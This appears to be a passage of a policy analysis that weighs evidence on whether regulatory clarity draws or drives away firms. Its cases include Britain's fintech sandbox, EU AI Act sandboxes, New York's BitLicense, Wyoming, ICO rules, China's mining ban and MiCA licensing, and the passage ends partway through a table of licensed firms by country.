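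To look for such effects, the researchers counted new fast-growing companies in each industry, excluding the sandbox firms. When a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money a year later.

The industry categories are broad, which weakens this evidence. About 44% of the matched sandbox companies fall under computer programming or other computer services, so the count includes many businesses that will never deal with a financial regulator. The researchers also tested nine time gaps for each outcome, from a year before entry to a year after, and with so many tests a few positive results could arise by chance.

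### Funding is not location

Neither study shows that the sandbox drew firms to Britain. Hellmann and colleagues report that only two of the 111 companies in the first five cohorts were incorporated outside the UK. Some founders may have come from abroad and set up a British company to apply, but neither team tracked where the firms started or where they would have gone without the sandbox. The extra American investors brought foreign money to Britain without any firm having to move.

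The sums were also small for a whole country. If each of the 111 companies had raised an extra $700,000, the total would have been about $78 million. UK venture capital investment was around £3.8 billion in 2016 alone. A scheme of this size could explain very little of the growth in Britain's share of the world's fintech start-up funding, which rose from under 15% in 2010–2014 to over 20% in 2015–2019. The second period also began almost two years before the first cohort entered.

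Investors might also have diverted some of the $78 million from other British firms. An investor who backs a sandbox start-up may turn down a similar one that the FCA rejected, leaving the country no better off. Cornelli and colleagues think this is unlikely to distort their estimate because the deals were small compared with the total capital available, but they did not measure where the money would otherwise have gone.

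### Did sandboxes raise investment in whole countries?

Goo and Heo compared nine places that opened sandboxes early, including the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia, with competitive economies that had not opened one. They found that fintech venture investment rose after the sandboxes opened and argued that removing regulatory uncertainty had brought in capital.

Nine cases are too few to establish that, and the timing was not random, since a government is more likely to open a sandbox when its fintech industry is already growing and its ministers want to promote it. The study also covered only the first year or two of each scheme. If the British figures are typical, only a few dozen firms had passed through a sandbox by then, too few to change a national total much. A sandbox might still have attracted investors by signalling that the government welcomed fintech, but that effect would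 come from the government's reputation, not from clearer rules.

Ojeda Plasencia's master's thesis, *Shopping for Convenience?* (2023), found no significant link between sandboxes and fintech equity funding in European countries from 2013 to 2021. It covers more years than Goo and Heo's study, but in both studies countries did not choose at random when to open sandboxes. Allen suggests that a sandbox loses value as a signal as more countries open one. If so, the 57th country to open one should expect a much smaller benefit than Britain got.

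A cross-border sandbox trial attracted few firms. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited companies to test a product in several countries at once, provided they met each country's criteria. Allen reports that 38 applied, nine passed the assessments and two reached live testing. There has been no second round. Even if each regulator explained its criteria clearly, a firm still had to satisfy all of them.

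### AI sandboxes in the EU

The EU AI Act requires every member country to set up an AI sandbox or share one with others. Amendments adopted this summer moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Most countries needed the extra time. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on what it had learned, so companies that had not taken part could use them too.

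An EU AI sandbox offers participants less than the British fintech sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that data protection, consumer and other laws still apply in full, apart from a narrow exception for some uses of personal data. Companies that take part in good faith are safe from fines under the AI Act. They leave with a report that officials must take into account when assessing the product, but it does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. A fintech can leave the British sandbox with a full licence, which is much more useful to show an investor.

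Official advice is most valuable while the technical standards are unfinished, but the new timetable leaves firms little time to use it. The main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. If a country opened its sandbox on the deadline and ran six-month tests as the FCA does, the first participants would finish after the duties began.

### Can companies shop between sandboxes?

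Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies pick the country with the most favourable reading of the EU AI Act. Under Article 58, taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. As with passporting, a company needs to go through the process only once, so it can choose a lenient authority and use the resulting report in every member state.

National authorities have some reason to be lenient. Ahern notes that countries that open sandboxes early do so partly in the hope of becoming a launchpad for AI businesses. Allen worries that regulators become cheerleaders for the firms they admit and reluctant to share information with regulators running similar trials elsewhere.

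Companies have had little chance to choose between sandboxes, since only one was running at the last count. The potential gain from choosing is also limited, because no country can waive the Act or data protection law for participants. A company would more likely pick a sandbox for its speed, expertise or computing power. Competition on these terms would be healthy unless some authorities also began to overlook risks.

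The EU is trying to make the sandboxes more alike. Article 58 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to adopt common rules on who can enter and how tests run. These rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). On 4 December 2026, member countries agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. But they are a recommendation, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as non-binding, so they do not override the AI Act's stricter approach.

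### What would a frontier developer gain?

National sandboxes mainly suit companies preparing to sell a high-risk product. A frontier developer's main duties under the Act concern the underlying model, and the EU's AI Office supervises those duties directly. Small companies also get priority and free entry, while the draft rules would let authorities charge larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025). Ahern adds that companies may worry about confidentiality, a concern that would be acute for a developer with an unreleased model.

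The British results suggest that large companies would not gain much even if they got into a sandbox. The British sandbox helped start-ups that investors had barely heard of and whose managers did not know financial law, which does not describe OpenAI or Google.

A frontier developer might have more use for the EU-level sandbox that the amended Article 57 allows the AI Office to open. It would cover products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a developer selling a recruitment tool based on its latest model could apply. Because fines rise with turnover, protection from them would be worth more to the developer than to a start-up. But small companies would have priority in this sandbox too. A successful test might persuade the developer to release the tool in Europe sooner, but it would give it no reason to move its researchers or build a data centre there.

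## Did New York's crypto licence drive firms out?

In June 2015 New York created the BitLicense, the first American state licence for cryptocurrency businesses. By mid-August at least 14 companies had stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply, and the press called it an exodus. But economists later found that crypto start-ups in New York raised more money after the rule than similar start-ups elsewhere.

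### What the licence demanded

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) introduced the licence after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoins. It covers companies that hold, transfer, exchange or issue virtual currency as a business in New York or for New York residents. Like the state's AI law, it applies to a company in San Francisco with customers in Manhattan.

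The application form was 31 pages long and asked for written policies on money laundering, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Orrick's *August 10 Deadline Set for New York Virtual Currency Firms to Apply* (2015). Compliance manuals, executives' fingerprints and other attachments could bring a completed application to 500 pages, lawyers said in Fortune's *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016).

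The fee was $5,000, but legal help cost far more. Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, reported that the exchange Coinsetter had spent nearly $50,000 on its application and that another exchange, Bitstamp, put its cost at about $100,000. Kraken, an exchange then based in San Francisco, said the licence cost more than it could earn from New York residents. Even the fee was a problem for the smallest companies. The founder of BitQuick told SiliconANGLE (2015) that many start-ups without outside funding "don't even stand a chance to try".

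### Who left and who stayed

ShapeShift, a currency exchange service, cut off New York users within days of the final rule. By the August deadline, Kraken, Bitfinex, BitQuick, BTCGuild, Eobot, Genesis Mining, GoCoin, LocalBitcoins, Paxful and Poloniex had followed, according to Roberts. SiliconANGLE also named Coinfloor and Bitcoinpaygate. WAMC, a public radio station in Albany, reported that Unbank had switched off its bitcoin cash machines in the state.

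Most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase, Circle and itBit. DFS received 22 applications by the deadline, according to FinTech Futures' *NYDFS* (2015). Coinsetter's chief executive disliked the rule but applied anyway, partly to avoid legal risk and partly because a licence might make customers feel safer. If fixed compliance costs were driving the exits, we would expect this split between large and small companies.

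Very few of these companies seem to have physically moved. Roberts wrote that leaving meant "literal moving trucks" for some, but named none of them. Kraken had no New York headquarters and just stopped serving the state's residents. The best-known supposed relocation was by Xapo, a bitcoin storage company that moved its headquarters to Switzerland in May 2015. Xapo denied that regulation was the reason (Fortune, 2015), and Roberts' article carries a correction for wrongly listing it among the companies leaving New York. DFS gave Xapo a BitLicense in 2018.

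The record shows at least 14 withdrawals of service from New York and no confirmed case of a company moving its office because of the licence. A three-person start-up could have moved without journalists noticing, but the companies that made the news mostly stopped serving New York customers, as one would expect when a rule applies according to where a firm's customers are.

Few other companies seem to have joined them over the next year. By October 2016 Marco Santori, a digital currency lawyer, counted at least 15 companies shunning New York. He was advising clients to focus on states like California, where he thought regulators were unlikely to act against them soon. These clients were choosing a place with no settled rule over one with a strict rule, so greater clarity did not attract them.

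People also disagreed about how clear the New York rule was. Coin Center's *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation* called it "ambiguous and discriminatory", while a 2016 Fortune article described a clear legal framework as the licence's main appeal. Coin Center is a cryptocurrency advocacy group and had reason to dislike the rule. Its complaint about ambiguity could still be right, because a rule can set out the required paperwork clearly and leave applicants unsure how the regulator will judge it.

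### How slowly the licences came

Companies that applied had to wait much longer than they expected:

| Date | BitLicenses issued since 2015 |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | 2 |
| May 2018 | 5 |
| June 2020 | 19 |
| 2026 | About 40 |

The number of approved companies usually given for June 2020 is 25. *BitLicense Recipients* (2020), a list of these companies, shows that six of them are trust companies, which hold a different kind of charter. The latest figure comes from The Block's *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense* (2026).

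In October 2016, 15 applications were still pending. DFS had denied four, and applicants had withdrawn another four. Most companies already operating in New York could carry on while they waited, but new companies could not, so the delay partly protected existing firms from competition. Patrick Murck, a lawyer at Harvard, warned that start-ups might struggle to raise money or expand in the meantime.

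### Did New York start-ups raise less money?

The evidence on funding contradicts Murck's prediction. In *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (2024, revised 2025), Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar studied crypto rules across the United States for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks.

The researchers scored each state every month by how many of 15 kinds of crypto rule it had in force. These included licence requirements, rules for crypto cash machines, sandboxes and the tax treatment of crypto income. They then compared the scores with the investment that crypto firms raised in each state from 2010 to 2022. In financial hubs, defined as the half of states with the larger finance industries, an increase of one standard deviation in the score, or roughly 1.4 extra rules, was associated with about 30% more capital.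 They found no statistically significant link in the other states.

The index counts rules without assessing whether they make the law clearer, as the researchers note. It doesn't measure stringency either, because a state gets a point for a sandbox or a tax exemption, just as it does for a licence requirement, and so can raise its score by being lenient.

Causation could also run the other way. The study found that lobbying by crypto firms was associated with more rules, especially in financial hubs, and firms may lobby hardest where they already expect to grow. To address this, the researchers predicted each state's score from other states' rules. The result for financial hubs held, although most versions of the prediction were weak.

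To test whether the BitLicense caused a change in funding, researchers compared crypto firms headquartered in New York with similar firms elsewhere, matched on age, industry, type of funding deal and the chief executive's gender and education. The data covered 152 firms for about two years either side of June 2015. Funding in the two groups had followed similar paths before the rule. Afterwards, the average New York firm raised about $1.1 million more than the comparison suggested it would have without the rule, somewhat above the $700,000 estimated for Britain's fintech sandbox.

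That average is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between firms and deals, the margin of error ran from about half as much capital to about six times as much, so the licence might have had no effect on the typical firm.

The result is stronger for start-ups, defined as firms in the year of their founding. Their funding in New York rose by a factor of 5.7 to 8.2 relative to older firms, depending on the adjustments, and this difference remained statistically significant. The factor is so large partly because new firms start from almost nothing. The estimates imply that New York start-ups raised about 80% less than older New York firms before the licence and about 22% more afterwards.

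The researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they treated California as if it had adopted the licence, to see whether start-ups in any venture capital centre would have shown the same rise. In the second, they compared New York's crypto firms with other New York fintechs, which did not need a BitLicense.

| Comparison | Average firm | Extra change for start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| New York crypto firms with similar firms elsewhere | 26% more, not significant after adjustment | 5.7 to 8.2 times |
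| California crypto firms with similar firms elsewhere | 23% more, not significant | No significant change |
| New York crypto firms with other New York fintechs | 53% more | 2.4 times |

California never adopted the licence, yet its estimated average gain from it was almost as large as New York's unadjusted gain, which is another reason to distrust the average. The start-up result is more credible because it does not appear in California and is smaller but still present in the comparison with New York fintechs. However, the study reports almost no statistical uncertainty for that comparison, which is hard to believe for firms in a single state.

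### Why would investors respond?

Aquilina and colleagues argue that the licence reduced the gap between what founders and investors knew about a firm. Funding increased most among the investors who usually know least. Foreign investors increased their funding of New York firms considerably more than American investors did, and investors who did not specialise in crypto also put in relatively more. Among young New York firms, those still operating in October 2023 had raised about three times as much as those that later went bankrupt, which suggests that investors had become better at picking firms.

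But very few start-ups could have shown investors a licence, because DFS had issued only three BitLicenses, to Circle, Ripple and Coinbase, by the time the data end in mid-2017. The researchers did not measure the effect of holding one, so their result is not evidence that approval works as a mark of quality. Knowing which rules a crypto business would face may have reassured investors instead. The researchers accept that lower policy uncertainty could have played a part, and they cannot separate its effect from their own explanation.

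Many of the firms may also have gained from the rules without the cost of applying for a licence. Software companies accounted for about 80% of the observations, and writing software for a crypto exchange does not in itself require a BitLicense. These companies could still benefit by selling to exchanges that now had clear obligations.

Another problem with the comparison is that firms outside New York also needed a licence if they dealt in virtual currency for New Yorkers, and some had just given up those customers. If this made it harder for them to raise money, firms in New York would look better without having gained anything. Because only one state adopted the licence, anything else that affected New York's crypto firms after mid-2015 would also look like an effect of the licence. The two further tests make a general boom in New York or in venture capital centres a less likely explanation,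 but they could not detect, for example, a few investors taking a particular interest in New York crypto start-ups.

The researchers suggest that their results also apply to AI. As with the British sandbox, any such benefit would probably go to little-known start-ups rather than frontier developers.

### How both accounts can be true

The press counted companies that stopped serving New Yorkers, while the study measured money raised by companies based in New York. Kraken, based in San Francisco, could stop serving New Yorkers in the same month that a Brooklyn software start-up closed its first funding round. Residents would then have fewer exchanges to choose from, even though local start-ups had more capital.

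Neither account covers founders who gave up before they started. Coin Center was most worried about this group, people in "garages and dorm rooms" who would look at the requirements and never apply. The study cannot include them, because its data come from funding deals. Their absence could make the licence look more successful by raising the average amount each company raises. Suppose ten founders each plan to start a company, and five of the companies would raise $2 million each and the other five $200,000 each. If the licence deters the founders of the five smaller companies, the average rises from $1.1 million to $2 million, but the total falls from $11 million to $10 million.

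Aquilina and colleagues think that more funding for start-ups suggests more were founded, but they did not count new firms directly. They also looked for young firms moving to New York but had too little data to draw a conclusion. In one set of securities filings, only 2.5% of American firms relocated during the period. The study therefore gives some evidence that the licence helped new firms in New York raise money, but almost none that it brought firms to the state.

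### Wyoming tried the opposite

Wyoming has passed more than 30 laws on digital assets since about 2017. These laws exempted virtual currency from the state's money transmission law, set up a regulatory sandbox and created a charter for crypto banks. Aquilina and colleagues, using data up to 2022, found no sustained rise in venture capital in the state.

Company registrations in Wyoming rose. Thousands of digital asset businesses have made the state their legal home, according to *Wyoming landed one of crypto's biggest names*, a report by the local news site WyoFile. Many do nothing there beyond hiring a registered agent and paying the state $100 at first and $60 a year after that. A Cheyenne lawyer who helps companies register told WyoFile that some later open offices, but others give up because they can't quickly hire 100 people in the state.

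Wyoming's greatest success came in June 2025, when Kraken moved its global headquarters to Cheyenne. Its chief executive named regulatory clarity, individual liberty and innovation among the reasons (Jean, 2025, *Crypto Whale Kraken Moves Headquarters To Wyoming From California*). Kraken had already closed its San Francisco headquarters in 2022, blaming crime in the city and citing its preference for remote work. It had more than 2,200 employees when it announced the move, and would not disclose how many worked in Wyoming. Of the 45 jobs it was advertising around that time, 42 were remote and the other three were in Washington, D.C., and San Francisco.

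Coinbase, the largest American exchange, instead leased 150,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco. Its chief executive explained, "We go to where the talent is." Wyoming's friendly and fairly clear laws attracted legal seats and one famous headquarters, but not a large workforce.

A state can settle only its own part of the law. Kraken's Wyoming bank waited five and a half years for an account giving it direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment system, according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Annouces Historic Approval of Federal Reserve Master Account for Kraken* (2026). The bank received a limited version in March 2026. Until then, the uncertainty that mattered to it was over federal policy, which Wyoming's legislature could not change.

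### The rule and the delay

The companies that withdrew from New York by August 2015 did so before anyone could know that licences would take years. They were reacting to the rule's requirements and the cost of applying, not to slow administration. The delays may explain why other companies stayed away later.

Much of the delay came from DFS, not the regulation. The rule gives the head of the department 90 days to decide on a complete application, according to former state senator David Carlucci. But Benjamin Lawsky, who had led the work on the licence, left the department just after the rule took effect, and some of the senior staff who understood it soon followed. His permanent successor, Maria Vullo, did not take over until June 2016. Vullo defended thorough reviews, saying that these companies handle real money.

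A firm could get a licence much faster under the same rule. Square, a payments company, applied in March 2018 and received its licence that June, according to a CoinDesk timeline (2020). Square was a large business and may have prepared its application unusually well, but its three-month wait shows that the rule's text did not make years of delay inevitable.

The rule also let the head of DFS grant a conditional licence, at his or her "sole discretion", to an applicant that did not yet meet every requirement, but DFS hardly used this quicker route. Sidley's *NYDFS Announces a Series of Virtual Currency Initiatives* (2020) described the department as reluctant to grant these licences. In June 2020 DFS proposed a clearer version, in which a new company could work with one that already had a licence. PayPal later entered the market by partnering with Paxos, a licensed company. The conditional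 licence had done little to attract applicants when they could not count on getting one, and DFS made it more useful by explaining when it would grant one.

Some of DFS's reviews were slow without being careful. An audit by the state comptroller found that DFS had relied on outdated and sometimes missing information about applicants' backgrounds, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024). DFS replied that it had since hired more staff and overhauled its policies. New York could therefore have made licensing faster and more predictable without lowering its standards, but this would not have helped companies that could not afford to apply.

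New York is now trying to make its licensing process easier to combine with those of other states. In October 2026 it agreed with Wyoming to coordinate oversight of digital asset companies and speed up licensing, according to PYMNTS's *New York, Wyoming Coordinate Digital Asset Oversight as Regulators Seek Greater Alignment* (2026).

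## When have crypto firms crossed borders because of rules?

The companies that rejected New York's BitLicense mostly stopped serving customers there without moving their offices. Some crypto activities move across borders more easily. A start-up can sell digital tokens online from almost any country, and a trader can open an account with a foreign exchange in an afternoon. Moving is harder for Bitcoin miners, who have to ship their machines, and for a company that serves Europeans, which can't take its customers with it. Governments have put strict rules on all four activities.

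### Token sales after the DAO Report

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens to the public, often before it has a product. ICOs raised about $7 billion worldwide in 2017 and nearly $20 billion in 2018, according to Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, in *Ban, Boom, and Echo!* Many sellers assumed that American securities law, which governs the sale of shares, did not apply to them. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded in a report on one project, the DAO, that its tokens were securities. The DAO Report created no new law, but its reasoning applied to many other tokens, and the SEC soon began taking action against sellers.

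Europe had no comparable rule at the time, and some European countries were trying to attract token sellers. To see whether ICOs shifted there, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted the offerings in eight world regions every month from January 2014 to December 2021. They then compared Europe's change after the report with the change elsewhere, a form of difference-in-differences:

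| ICOs per month | Europe | Average of the other seven regions |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2017 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| From July 2017 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Change | +16.1 | +2.2 |

Europe therefore gained about 14 more offerings a month than the other regions did. Excluding the crypto hubs of Switzerland, the UK, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar reduced the figure to 5.7. Most of the gain was in these hubs, though other European countries gained too.

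The estimate of 14 rests on the generous assumption that without the DAO Report, Europe would have added only as many offerings as the average of regions such as Africa and Oceania. But Europe already hosted 43% of the world's ICOs, and in a boom a large market usually adds more than a small one. Europe's monthly count grew about 7.2 times and the rest of the world's about 5.4 times. If Europe had also grown 5.4 times, it would have had about 14 offerings a month instead of 18.7, so the extra gain would be between four and five. A proportional growth model in the study's appendix gives a similar result, an effect of about a third.

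Eight regions are also too few for much statistical confidence. Sharma and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other regions, as if the report had affected that region instead, and Europe's result was the largest by far. But even if the report had changed nothing, Europe would have had a one in eight chance of coming first. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower.

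North America gained about 1.3 offerings a month relative to the other regions, whereas a mass exodus of sellers from the United States should have produced a relative loss. The boom could still have hidden some departures. The study also located each project by its registered company where possible, so it would count a founder who set up a Swiss company but kept working in California as European.

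With those reservations, the result counts somewhat against the claim that clear rules attract firms. The DAO Report made American law easier to predict, and if it had any effect on where sellers registered, it drove them away. Many had been relying on the ambiguity it reduced. A defender of clear rules could reply that the SEC had not clarified enough, since sellers still had to work out whether its reasoning covered their own token. Sharma and colleagues call the report a clarification but also suggest that it may have increased uncertainty. Switzerland's regulator gave clearer guidance by sorting tokens into payment, utility and asset tokens, but it did so only in February 2018. Europe's relative gain began right after July 2017, so the Swiss guidance cannot explain how the shift started.

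### A rush after two bans

China and South Korea banned ICOs in September 2017. Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker studied the effects using 3,838 offerings in up to 108 countries between mid-2015 and autumn 2019. They found that the bans raised the number of ICOs in other countries by 83%, after allowing for earlier growth, the price of bitcoin, news coverage and other influences. The number then fell by 21% a quarter, fast enough to erase the increase in about three quarters.

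Most of the projects in the rush were weak. Experts on the website ICObench scored offerings from one to five. The number of offerings that scored two or less rose by 133% after the bans and then fell by 45% a quarter, while the number that scored four or more hardly changed. The total money raised did not jump either, so the countries that received these projects gained very little.

The study didn't track where founders came from, so the 83% doesn't establish that Chinese and Korean founders moved abroad. Bellavitis and colleagues suggest instead that founders in other countries hurried to sell tokens before their own governments copied the bans. Those founders would have been reacting to a foreign rule without moving. This explanation also shows a limit to the theory that firms wait while rules are uncertain, because a founder with a thin business plan and a website has little to lose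 by going early and could lose the whole opportunity by waiting.

The bans affected expectations everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected country to compare against. They also came within ten weeks of the DAO Report, during a boom that took bitcoin to about $20,000 that December. Europe's gain overlapped with the worldwide rush, and neither study can fully separate the effect of the American report from that of the Asian bans.

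### Traders mostly stayed put

Moving a trade is easier than moving a token sale, because the trader only needs an account elsewhere. Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, looked for such moves after regulators announced new licences, prosecuted exchanges or took other major actions.

The researchers used event studies, which compare trading volume after an announcement with the normal volume. Suppose American exchanges usually handle 100,000 bitcoins a day, but only 80,000 a day after a new rule. The abnormal volume is then minus 20,000 a day, and if nothing else happened that week, the rule is a likely cause. The researchers tested dozens of actions in six major jurisdictions, using data on bitcoin and Ethereum trades from 56 exchanges.

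In *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), their summary for The Regulatory Review, Feinstein and Werbach report that almost none of the tests found an effect. They found no significant shift away from places such as the United States, where firms complained about enforcement and uncertainty, or towards more welcoming countries. On this evidence, claims that rules will attract or repel business both look exaggerated.

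A finding of no change, give or take 5%, rules out a large exodus, but with a margin of 100% it rules out almost nothing. For some of the 23 American actions tested, the margin was so wide that trading could have stopped completely or more than doubled. Each of those results is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that so many tests, across several countries and types of rule, showed no consistent pattern. If regulation regularly drove out a large share of traders, the estimates should have tended to show a fall in trading.

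Event studies can still miss a slow decline, or one that began before the announcement because traders expected it. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations*, which covers six markets with 99% of world trading, found that local rules affected bitcoin's price only briefly but discouraged trading in the longer term. The effect was weaker in countries with more open financial markets. The results of both studies are consistent with traders leaving gradually over many months.

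Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, found much stronger reactions. News of general bans, or of regulators treating cryptocurrencies as securities, hurt the market most. News that a government planned a legal framework designed for cryptocurrencies coincided with strong gains. This is some of the better evidence that investors like tailored rules, but they may like such a framework because it is lenient, because it is clear, or because it signals that the government won't impose a ban. A rise in the market also doesn't mean that any business has moved to the country writing the framework. Feinstein and Werbach also found that the worldwide price fell after some kinds of rule, but they didn't find that trading had changed location.

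*The Dog that Didn't Bark*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues from its results that if even crypto traders don't flee regulation, governments should worry less about flight in industries where moving is harder. That would follow only if the rules gave traders much reason to leave. A trader may put up with the nuisance of an identity check to stay on an exchange with plenty of buyers and sellers. An industry with higher moving costs could still leave if its rules cost far more.

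The study also left out some reactions. Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that a few outright bans did affect trading, and that many token sellers registered outside the United States. Exchanges that served Americans sometimes declined to list certain tokens. Those exchanges stayed, but their customers got fewer products, much as New Yorkers did after the BitLicense.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

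Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by running specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the bitcoin ledger. In September 2019 China had about three quarters of the world's mining power. Its share had fallen to roughly 38% by the time the government banned mining in 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

The network lost 38% of its computing power that June, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off more or less together. It had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. Shares of world mining changed as follows, with the January figures coming from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022):

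| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Roughly 38% just before the ban | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

Shares of global mining capacity exaggerate the migration, because every other country's share rises when China's machines shut down. The American share would have reached about 27% without any new machines. Total capacity is a better guide. The United States was already gaining miners before the ban. Its capacity grew by 66% between January and June 2021, before most Chinese miners could have moved, and by another 63% in the two months to August, more than double the earlier monthly pace.

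Some of the mining machines that disappeared from China's figures had probably never left the country. Reported Chinese mining went from zero in August 2021 to 22.3% of the world total in September. The Cambridge researchers point out that nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret and disguised their location. The data come from mining pools, which combine miners' computing power and report where their members appear to be connecting from. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Ireland is therefore counted in Ireland. Ireland and Germany together had about 9% of reported mining in August, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

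Covert mining on that scale would mean that the August figures overstate how much hardware crossed the border. It is impossible to say exactly how much stayed, but the ban clearly did not end mining in China. In November 2025 a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's global share of mining at 14%, the third largest. Miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces.

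Legal certainty was at most one of the attractions for miners who did leave. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists cheap power, available hosting space and favourable state laws as possible reasons why Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had over half of American capacity. Kazakhstan offered a quick refuge close to China, but then suffered power cuts, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. Russia was also nearby and had plenty of energy, yet its capacity fell by more than a third between August and January. The Centre suggests political risk as one explanation, since Russia's central bank was lobbying for a ban. Miners who had just paid to move their machines would have good reason to avoid a country that might force them to move again.

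### One licence for the whole EU

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is a test of whether firms will leave a market of 450 million people. Before MiCA, a crypto company usually had to register under anti-money-laundering law in each EU country where it operated. MiCA replaced these registrations with a more demanding licence, which a firm gets from one national authority and can use across the EU. The licensing rules took effect on 30 December 2024, and firms already in business had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get a licence.

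A company can't escape MiCA by moving to Dubai if it still serves Europeans. ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), from the EU's financial markets supervisor, says that firms outside the EU may not offer crypto services to EU clients, with a narrow exception for clients who approach the firm unprompted (reverse solicitation). MiCA is therefore a market-based rule, but it also requires firms seeking European clients to set up a licensed company inside the EU.

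Regulators had granted 244 licences across the EU and the neighbouring countries that share its single market by the deadline, according to *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended* (2026) by Ecovis, a law firm that helps companies apply. The register listed 204 on 22 May, so about 40 appear to have been granted in the last six weeks. ESMA (2026) had warned in June that some significant providers might miss the deadline and would then have to wind down their EU business.

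### How many firms did MiCA remove?

It is hard to say how many companies MiCA pushed out, because nobody knows how many there were. Hogan Lovells' *As MiCA’s transitional periods expires, Europe’s crypto market faces a reckoning* (2026) cites industry estimates of more than 3,000 registrations in 2024 and predicts that about 75% of the earlier firms will lose their status. Ecovis puts the share leaving at 75–80%.

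These figures are inconsistent. If 75% of 3,000 firms had left, 750 would remain, three times the number of licences. If the 244 licensed firms were the surviving 20–25%, the original group would have numbered only about 1,000 to 1,200. It would have been smaller still because the 244 include banks, and possibly newcomers.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the larger figure counts registrations and the smaller one counts companies. A company operating in five countries needed five registrations. If the average company had 2.5 registrations, 3,000 registrations would belong to 1,200 companies. Countries also differed in which businesses they required to register, so adding up the registers mixes different kinds of business.

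Estonia was one of the first European countries to license crypto firms, and Coincub's *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026), an industry publication, says registration there used to be cheap. It counted 37 Estonian licences under the old rules and none on the MiCA register in April 2026. One firm had been added by late May. These counts don't separate companies with customers from companies that existed mainly on paper. A firm that registered in Estonia because it was cheap, and never built a business there, might let its licence lapse without affecting any employees or customers.

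Poland makes the total even harder to interpret. It had over 1,400 registrations, nearly half of the European count, but had issued no MiCA licences by the deadline because the president had rejected the necessary national law three times. Polish firms faced a strict European rule and had no way to comply with it at home. Ecovis reports that some were considering a move to other European countries where the authorities were processing applications. If they leave, it will be because Poland lacked a licensing procedure, since the rules will be equally strict in their new country.

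Cost probably explains many of the other exits. The minimum capital is modest, between €50,000 and €150,000, but applicants must also show that they have suitable managers, compliance staff, risk controls and secure computer systems. Hogan Lovells observes that established firms mostly got licences while smaller ones dropped out, the same split as in New York. Expectations also changed during the process. ESMA indicated in early 2025 that supervisors would go easier on smaller and simpler firms, but by the time it said that there were effectively no low-risk providers, some firms were already deep into their applications.

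Neither law firm traced where the departing companies went, so the exits don't show that business moved abroad. Many firms may have closed or stopped serving Europeans. But European investors can still use decentralised exchanges, which run on software without a central company. The EU's systemic risk board has noted that some investors use them to obtain tokens that don't comply with MiCA. Trading may therefore leave the regulated market while the firms that handled it disappear.

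### Did firms shop for an easy regulator?

As with the EU's AI sandboxes, passporting gives firms a reason to look for the most lenient authority. By 22 May 2026, 91 of the 204 licensed firms had arranged to operate in 27 or more countries, according to MEXC (2026), a crypto exchange that compiled figures from the official register. Their home countries were:

| Home country | Licensed firms |
|---|---|
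| Germany | 55 |
| Netherlands | 25 |
| France | 17 |
| Malta | 13 |
| Cyprus | 12 |
| Ireland | 12 |
| Czech Republic | 7 |
| Luxembourg | 7 |
| Lithuania | 6 |
| Estonia | 1 |

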